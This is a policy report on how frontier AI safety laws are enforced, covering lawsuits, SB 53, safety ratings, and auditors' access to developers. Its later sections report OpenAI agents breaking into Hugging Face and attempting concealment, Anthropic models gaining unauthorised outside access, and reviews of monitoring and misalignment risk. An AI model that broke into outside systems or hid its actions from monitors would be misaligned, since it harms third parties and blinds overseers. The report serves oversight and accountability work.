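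Suppose that a developer skips a required test and this raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 100,000. For a group of 500,000 members, the expected loss is five lives, worse than in the pesticide case. But the pesticide would very probably have made at least one member ill, whereas there is a 99.999% chance that the skipped test makes no difference to anyone. In 2007 the same appeals court told Public Citizen, a consumer group challenging a tyre safety rule, that it had to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. A lawsuit over the skipped test would almost certainly fail the second requirement.

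Developers' own estimates of the danger are much higher. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. But that figure covers the whole industry. A plaintiff would have to connect the danger to one defendant's conduct and show that a court order would reduce the danger. The defendant could reply that its rivals would carry on even if the court stopped it.

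State courts do not have to follow these federal limits. In 1986 California's voters passed Proposition 65, a law on toxic chemicals that anyone can enforce in the public interest after giving 60 days' notice. California could therefore create a citizen suit for frontier AI that requires no personal injury. This would be harder in New York, because its courts usually expect a plaintiff to have suffered a harm different from the general public's.

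### Who can enforce the state laws

Neither California nor New York has created a private right to sue over frontier AI safety. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act also leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. SB 53 separately allows employees to sue a developer that retaliates against them for whistleblowing.

Other AI bills of the same period did include private rights to sue. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, lets a person injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 per violation. The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Both measures are for people harmed by a product, and neither would let a public interest group enforce a developer's safety framework.

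The attack on Hugging Face put pressure on California to revise SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A wider duty to report incidents would be useful, but it would not give outsiders a way to enforce the law.

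### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

A watchdog group can publicly allege violations even without standing to sue. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a small nonprofit, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, promising to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

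OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. It assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied, and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

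Based on the published documents, the Midas Project has a good case. OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers privately, or that its older ratings served the same purpose, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they make under their frameworks. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each of the 12 missing tiers did.

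The Attorney General does not appear to have responded publicly to the allegation. He was already investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the state was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly. When he sued OpenAI in November, the complaint's title page cited two older laws, not SB 53.

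If SB 53 allowed citizen suits as the Clean Water Act does, the Midas Project could have given notice on 14 September and sued from 13 November. The Attorney General could have blocked that suit by suing over the missing tiers himself. Either way, a judge would probably have had to decide whether OpenAI broke the law. Currently, the state can leave that question unanswered without giving a reason. It may have good reasons, since an attack on another company is more serious than a missing assessment, but the Midas Project has no way to find out whether it does.

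### Four nonprofits against five developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits took a more ambitious approach by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader founded in 1971. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team. They filed Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* in a California state court, where the federal rules on injury do not apply directly.

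California's Unfair Competition Law, or UCL, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law firm Steptoe counts it among the most significant state consumer protection laws in the country (*California’s Unfair Competition Law and Consumers Legal Remedies Act 2025 Annual Overview*, 2026). A practice can be "unlawful" under the UCL because it breaks another law. California courts have let plaintiffs rely on laws that private parties cannot enforce directly, unless lawmakers ruled this out. Since SB 53 reserves only its civil penalties for the Attorney General, a group that met the UCL's other conditions might be able to seek an injunction against a developer that violated its own safety framework. Courts do not seem to have decided this yet.

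The nonprofits chose broader targets. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI improve itself in repeated cycles
- building AI that matches or exceeds people's abilities at most mental tasks
- deploying models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into outsiders' computers
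- deploying models that may slip out of their makers' control

They also argue that these practices create a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers health or interferes with the use of property across a community. Private plaintiffs can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way. The nonprofits may avoid that rule by suing under the UCL, but they still have to meet the UCL's own rule on who can sue.

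The nonprofits want two injunctions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had when the complaint was filed. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

#### The need to have lost money

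Until 2004 anyone could sue under the UCL, and some lawyers took advantage of this. One firm, Trevor Law Group, sued large numbers of car repair shops over minor violations and pressed them to settle. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to show that they suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

An advocacy group rarely loses money the way a cheated customer does. ABC News reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the potential harms of the companies' models. According to EconoTimes, the complaint makes this claim for Irreplaceable in particular.

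California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*. The association, which represents doctors, estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. The court ruled that staff time can count as lost money or property if a group spends it responding to a threat to its genuine, existing mission. Time spent preparing for or pursuing the lawsuit does not count.

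This gives the nonprofits a realistic chance of passing the test. They will need to show what work they gave up, when and why. This could be hard for a group like the Alliance for Secure AI, because the companies can argue that responding to AI risks is its normal work. A consumer or child-safety group can more easily show that it had other plans, but it has to explain how frontier models threaten its older mission. If only one of the four nonprofits passes, the case can continue with that group.

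The nonprofits also have to connect their losses to each company. The complaint opens with five incidents: the attack on Hugging Face, an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, access to an Australian health database, a false tip to police in Philadelphia and access to vote data in Georgia. It cites news reports that attribute these incidents to OpenAI or Anthropic, so staff time spent responding to them would be weak evidence against Google, Meta or SpaceX.

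Federal judges would probably be less receptive to the whole argument. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled against medical groups that opposed an abortion drug and claimed standing because they had diverted resources to the issue. The Court said that an organisation cannot gain standing simply by spending money.

#### The remedy

Winning the injunctions would be much harder than establishing standing. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds substantial evidence of safety problems but a considerably more difficult case for injunctions. He points out that understanding a model incompletely does not mean having no control over it. A judge would also have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another, then supervise research at five companies. California judges sometimes decline UCL cases that would require them to set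 complicated economic policy, and the companies are likely to ask the court to do so here. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports similar doubts among lawyers about suing to prevent an AI disaster.

The nonprofits might have a better chance of winning a narrower order, such as one barring a company from testing hacking agents on computers that can reach the internet. Such an order would address harm that has already occurred, and a judge could tell whether the company had obeyed it.

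### The Attorney General's suit

Four days later, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI in the same court, also alleging a UCL violation and a public nuisance. A public prosecutor does not have to show lost money or property. The case is also narrower, since it concerns one company's conduct. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled customers and the public by assuring them that its testing was secure.

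| | Nonprofits | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Five developers | OpenAI |
| Main allegation | Building systems they cannot control | Unsafe testing and misleading assurances |
| Must have lost money or property | Yes | No |
| Remedies sought | Two injunctions | Injunction, abatement of the nuisance and civil penalties |
| Could subpoena documents before suing | No | Yes |

The state may also have a financial reason to sue under the UCL rather than SB 53. UCL penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each misled customer as a separate violation, and 400 violations at the maximum penalty would match SB 53's $1 million cap. Private plaintiffs cannot claim these penalties.

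Other states have asked for orders nearly as ambitious as the nonprofits'. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued in October to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these eight states filed separately but used the same lawyers and much of the same text.

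This activity weakens the claim that only a private right to sue could get a developer into court. But attorneys general choose their cases, and elections can replace them with people who choose differently. A state that benefits from a developer's taxes and jobs may also be reluctant to sue, even if the developer has done nothing to win it over.

### Collective actions in Europe

European consumer groups may have a more secure route to court. The EU's Representative Actions Directive, adopted in 2020, lets approved organisations sue businesses whose breaches of certain EU laws harm, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the list of laws the directive covers. An organisation can seek an injunction without proving that any consumer lost money or that the business was at fault. It can also seek compensation or another remedy for consumers who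 were harmed.

Each EU country approves its own organisations. To sue in another EU country, an organisation must have worked publicly on consumer protection for at least a year, be a nonprofit, be independent of business interests and disclose how it is funded. These conditions would help in choosing a public interest group under tripartism, because they make it harder for a developer to fund a group that favours it. Courts can order a business to produce evidence, which would help an organisation that has no right to see the AI Office's files. But the loser normally pays the winner's costs, and a small organisation may not be able to take that risk.

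It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier AI safety. The directive protects consumers, so it would not help a business such as Hugging Face. A consumer organisation might have a strong case if a popular chatbot manipulated its users. It would have more trouble arguing that a weak test for biological weapons harms people as consumers, rather than as members of the public. Because only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, a developer could also argue that national courts have no power to decide whether it broke them. A consumer organisation could reply that lawmakers put the whole Act on the directive's list. Until a court settles this, a consumer organisation would be unwise to depend on the directive.

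### Whether to add a private right

A private right to sue would increase enforcement most where a violation is clear but too small to interest a busy attorney general. The missing risk tiers may be an example. The right would also make capturing the regulator less useful, because a developer would have to win over the group too. The group would not have to sue often, because officials would know it could challenge a deal like Laidlaw's.

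Opponents worry that courts will give developers contradictory instructions. While the nonprofits want a court to halt AI development, another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow it down, according to a CBS News report that Bot Mutiny cites. But this conflict arose without a private right to enforce any frontier AI law. Lawmakers could limit such conflicts by sending all SB 53 cases to one court and letting the Attorney General take them over, as long as the group that sued could object to a weak settlement.

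Lawsuits filed to extract settlements are a problem in California. Under Proposition 65, a private plaintiff keeps a quarter of any civil penalty, and lawyers' fees have often made up most of what businesses pay to settle. Clean Water Act plaintiffs keep none of the penalties, but the prospect of legal fees can still encourage weak cases. Frontier developers are also less vulnerable to such suits than car repair shops, because they can afford to fight them. The greater risk may be that a developer exhausts a small nonprofit's funds through legal costs, or responds with subpoenas of its own.

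The most serious objection is that fear of lawsuits will make developers disclose less. SB 53 turns a developer's promises into legal duties, and the Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had promised something specific. If any group could sue over a broken promise, company lawyers would have a strong reason to replace "we will assign a risk tier" with "we may consider relevant risks". The Attorney General's power to sue creates the same incentive, but a private right would strengthen it. Lawmakers would therefore need to specify what a framework must contain, including the tests a developer must run and the results it must publish.

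With that change, California should let an approved public interest group sue to enforce SB 53. The group would have to give 60 days' notice, and all penalties would go to the state. At first the right would work mainly for violations visible in published documents. To file a credible complaint about a hidden violation, such as a developer's failure to report an incident, the group would need evidence from inside the company.

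## Safety ratings based on published documents

The Midas Project made its allegation against OpenAI by comparing the company's published promises with what it later released. Safety raters make similar comparisons across many companies and turn the results into grades. Raters have no legal powers, so their influence depends on publicity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) openly aims to pressure companies through their reputations.

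### How the AI Safety Index grades a company

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute chose 37 indicators in six domains, which range from outside testing of models before release to lobbying and military contracts. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks (standard tests of how models behave) and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five companies replied.

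Seven experts, most of them professors, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They graded against an absolute standard, so every company could fail. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The table shows the overall results and four of the domains. "Existential safety" means preparing to control systems that match or exceed human abilities.

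| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F | F |
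| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F |

Letter grades make small differences in scores look larger than they are. The institute's full report gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C is consistent with the other grades, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI scored 0.02 below that.

Some indicators are also debatable measures of safety. In the information-sharing domain, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. A company could reject that call and still test its models carefully. The domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, the same as existential safety.

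The institute publishes the evidence and quotes some of the experts' comments, but it keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a C means that the experts agreed or that some gave an A and others an F.

### From a company's framework to a score

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management, rates only safety frameworks. Its most detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the subject and 100% if the commitment is exemplary. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

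One criterion concerns external audits. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic promised that a third party would review its compliance about once a year, but the review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a required safety report without judging whether the report was right. Anthropic received 75% after one researcher proposed a score and two others checked it against the scores of other companies.

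G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90% for promising annual external audits and outside advice on its assessments. OpenAI got 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but not of whether it follows its framework. Google DeepMind and Meta each got 10% for mentioning that they might involve outside experts.

Anthropic's 75% looks generous for a review that does not assess whether the safeguards work. But readers can see how the researchers reached it, because the study includes a quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores. This makes SaferAI's scores easier to challenge than those of the institute's panel. SaferAI also has a clear conflict of interest, even if its scores are fair, because it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. It discloses this in a footnote.

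### Low scores on independent oversight

Anthropic scored highest in the study with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational, since other dangerous industries took decades to develop such practices. That makes 54% a fairer target than 100%, and every company was far below it.

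Independent oversight was one of the weakest areas. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for overseeing risk, and seven of the 12 frameworks had nothing on internal audits of AI risk. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored well for having a board committee that oversees risk. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties vet how it tests for dangerous capabilities.

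All 12 scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A developer may still let evaluators publish freely, but its framework would not stop it from suppressing a bad result.

These scores are already out of date for some companies. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The study does not score the new version.

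### Why raters disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5% in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta, but SaferAI's study put Meta ahead, 21% to 20%.

The ratings differ mainly because the raters measure different things. AI Lab Watch gives 27% of its weight to risk assessment, where Google DeepMind scored 29% and Meta 1%. It gives another 14% to support for safety research, which contributed about 8 of Google DeepMind's 21 points. Stelling and colleagues consider only the commitments in a framework, not published research or test reports. In their rating, Meta gained points for describing specific threats and how it would monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind lost points for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

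The one-point gap in SaferAI's ratings is also too small to mean much. If the study had counted risk treatment twice, Google DeepMind would have led 21.8% to 21%.

A company's safety rating can change because the rater changed its method. Semafor reported in July 2025 that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, after scoring only half as much the previous October. Google DeepMind objected that the rating did not take all its safety efforts into account. The objection has some merit, because SaferAI's 2024 rating covered all public documents, including research, and SaferAI later narrowed its scope to frameworks. This change may explain some of Google DeepMind's fall.

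The raters agree more about the extremes. All three put Anthropic first and give xAI a low score. But the ratings are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its safety frameworks domain and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in another domain. A mistake by either of those raters could affect two ratings. According to the institute, Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch in September 2025, so fewer active raters remain to catch such mistakes.

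### What companies write and what they do

A company can raise its SaferAI score just by rewriting its framework. If Google DeepMind adopted governance commitments as strong as G42's, its governance score would rise from 12% to 38%. Its overall score would rise to 27%, enough for third place, even if nothing changed inside the company.

Scores can fall for the same reason. In August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils that might review its safety decisions, but a later version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Both companies lost points, although Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell whether practices also got worse.

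Fear of lawsuits under SB 53 gives developers a reason to make their promises vaguer. Ratings give them a reason to be specific, since vague promises score badly, but a low grade may worry a company less than a lawsuit would.

A company can also have well-written policies and still behave badly. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. SaferAI's method cannot take such a failure into account, but the institute's can, at least when the failure becomes public. For example, the institute's experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

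The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It also says it cannot assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this, and that it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much a rating can miss. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in early July 2026, a few days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The first warning signs appeared inside OpenAI before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but they were not public. The experts did spot a related weakness. OpenAI had told the institute that outsiders finished testing a model only after many of its own staff had started using it. This was a useful warning about risks inside the company, but a reader could not have learned from it that OpenAI was failing to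 contain its agents.

One incident cannot show whether highly rated companies are generally safer. Stelling and colleagues treat the link between a better framework and lower risk as an assumption, and suggest that future research compare companies' commitments with their practices. Until someone does this, a rating is better evidence of what a company has promised or disclosed than of how dangerous its models are.

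### How a grade could influence a developer

Customers could avoid companies with poor grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises buyers to use the index to judge a supplier's governance rather than to rank its products, since the grades do not certify that a particular model is safe. Investors could use ratings to spot companies that might face lawsuits or new regulation. Both uses are plausible, but there seems to be no study of whether AI safety grades have changed what anyone buys or invests in.

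Companies that compete for scarce researchers might also worry that a bad grade would put applicants off. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. Their evidence is thin. None of the four works they cite is about AI developers, and one, presumably cited in error, is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian students.

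Regulators may be the most promising audience. The institute lists its evidence alongside the relevant parts of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, and SaferAI quotes the exact passages it considers weak. An official with little time could use either to decide what to ask a developer. A public list of weaknesses would also make it slightly harder for a captured regulator to claim that it saw no problem. But a low grade does not prove that a company broke the law, and a regulator can ignore it.

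The most direct evidence that the index influences companies comes from the institute's president, Max Tegmark, who is not a neutral source. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported Tegmark's view that companies were taking the index more seriously. He noted that four of the five American companies had answered the survey and that Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy. A rating can probably persuade a company to disclose a little more, but the number of companies answering has not grown since then. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, counted five in December 2025, and five answered in 2026, when xAI stopped taking part. By 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

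Companies have been backing away from their more demanding commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Among the eight companies in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, only Meta's overall grade rose, while four companies' grades fell and three stayed the same.

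The institute had added an expert to the panel, along with two indicators on safety incidents and military use, so changes in method may explain some of the lower grades. Companies might also have retreated further without the index. But if a bad grade hurt a company enough to outweigh competitive pressure, the leading developers would probably have kept their promises to pause.

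## Evaluators and auditors with access to private information

Safety raters know little beyond what developers publish. In Ayres and Braithwaite's game, a group that cannot see what a firm is doing always does best by being strict, even if it is 99% sure that the firm is complying. Being strict gives the group a higher payoff whether the firm complies (T exceeds R) or cheats (P exceeds S). Access to private information therefore changes how a group acts.

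Punishment deters less when it is based on less accurate information. Suppose a group plays tit for tat and judges the firm's last move correctly with probability q. It punishes a firm that cheated with probability q and a firm that complied with probability 1 − q, so cheating raises the chance of punishment by 2q − 1. A group that is right 75% of the time therefore provides half the deterrent of one that is always right. Independent evaluators can't punish a developer themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to regulators and campaigners who act on their findings.

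### What different kinds of access reveal

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How a released model behaves, and some ways around its safeguards | Unreleased models and internal use |
| Deeper model access | What a model can do without safeguards, and its raw reasoning | How staff use and supervise it |
| Internal documents | The evidence behind a company's safety claims | Anything the company did not write down or share |
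| Staff interviews | How people made decisions and collected data | What staff do not know or will not say |
| Continuing presence | Whether daily practice matches the rules | Teams and systems the evaluator cannot enter |

An evaluator usually needs several kinds of access at once. Documents may describe an alarm that staff ignore when they are busy, and an evaluator may need to interview staff to learn that a set of logs leaves out the most important week. Evaluators who tested only public products would never have found the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI used it only internally.

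### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. At AAL-3 they take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any significant deception by the company.

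Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors would need access to staff, the inner workings of models, training processes, and records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so the paper calls for research and early trials. To rule out deception, for example, an auditor would have to know that the model it tested was the one the company uses and that nobody had edited the logs.

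The auditors would also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees public companies' auditors. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, work on standard terms and observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from industry. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would become more important if developers adopted the proposals. That is a reason to read the recommendations critically, although these contributors also know best what current access lacks.

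### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face began on 29 July 2026 with a planned two-day visit. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and added a broader set of transcripts covering agents that had used the message board. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and had spoken to nine researchers in some depth.

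The extra visits improved the investigation. "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and the team thought it was a stage of a project until they learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The investigation also changed the public account of the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

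But the team could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said even its own researchers could no longer access. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack.

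OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, including ones about the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. METR had earlier recommended that such investigations also examine whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The agreement left out all three. The question about a pattern became important in November, when the California Attorney General alleged that OpenAI had repeatedly lost control of agents during testing.

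OpenAI could redact any private information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others. They state that the public report notes any other redaction important to their conclusions.

### A review of Anthropic's risk report

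In October METR examined the main argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The *Risk Report* argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It cited the models' limited ability to act covertly and safeguards that would probably catch or limit harmful behaviour.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a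 higher risk.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement itself. An argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, while a strong argument about safeguards might last longer.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after the company commented, but their conclusions stayed the same. However, Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its own report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

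### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research could leave less time to develop safeguards for each new model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

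METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. From Anthropic's benchmark index, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

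METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a benchmark analysis that readers can judge, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic explains in the report that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

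Access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the version given to METR put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been literally true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

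METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The difference mattered because crossing a threshold of this kind has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy.

### What the developers changed

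Preparing evidence for METR led Anthropic to discover an incident that its own scan had missed, before METR had read the evidence. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic had announced three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the scan had not covered, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

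METR's criticism has also led to better evidence. In March, METR (2026) assessed two versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI and expected the company to update the public text to match the later version. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic supplied the survey questions, some monitoring results and an internal review for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

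On 10 November, five days after the acceleration assessment appeared, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone does not prove it.

OpenAI's response is harder to judge because the agreement excluded the company's planned fixes from METR and Redwood's assessment. OpenAI said the assessment informed its own analysis of the attack. None of these cases provides public evidence that a developer delayed or withdrew a model because an evaluator objected.

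### Dependence on the host

| | OpenAI attack | Anthropic risk report | Anthropic acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Transcripts, messages and interviews | Internal report only | Internal data, interviews and private report |
| Company's rights over publication | Could redact private information | Could veto or redact | Could redact private information |
| What it withheld from the published review | Most direct quotations and some figures | Nothing | Most of the strongest evidence |

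A developer can influence a review without editing it, by choosing an easier question, inviting the evaluator after the important decision has been made, or providing a sample of logs that makes the problem look smaller. Redaction is easier to notice than any of these, provided the evaluator is allowed to disclose it.

The hope of being invited back can also influence evaluators. Wijk and colleagues candidly acknowledge that their awareness that they might discourage developers from bringing in outside investigators affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. This confirms that a developer can influence an evaluator without making a threat. In the capture game, the prospect of future access is a form of lobbying that requires little from the developer.

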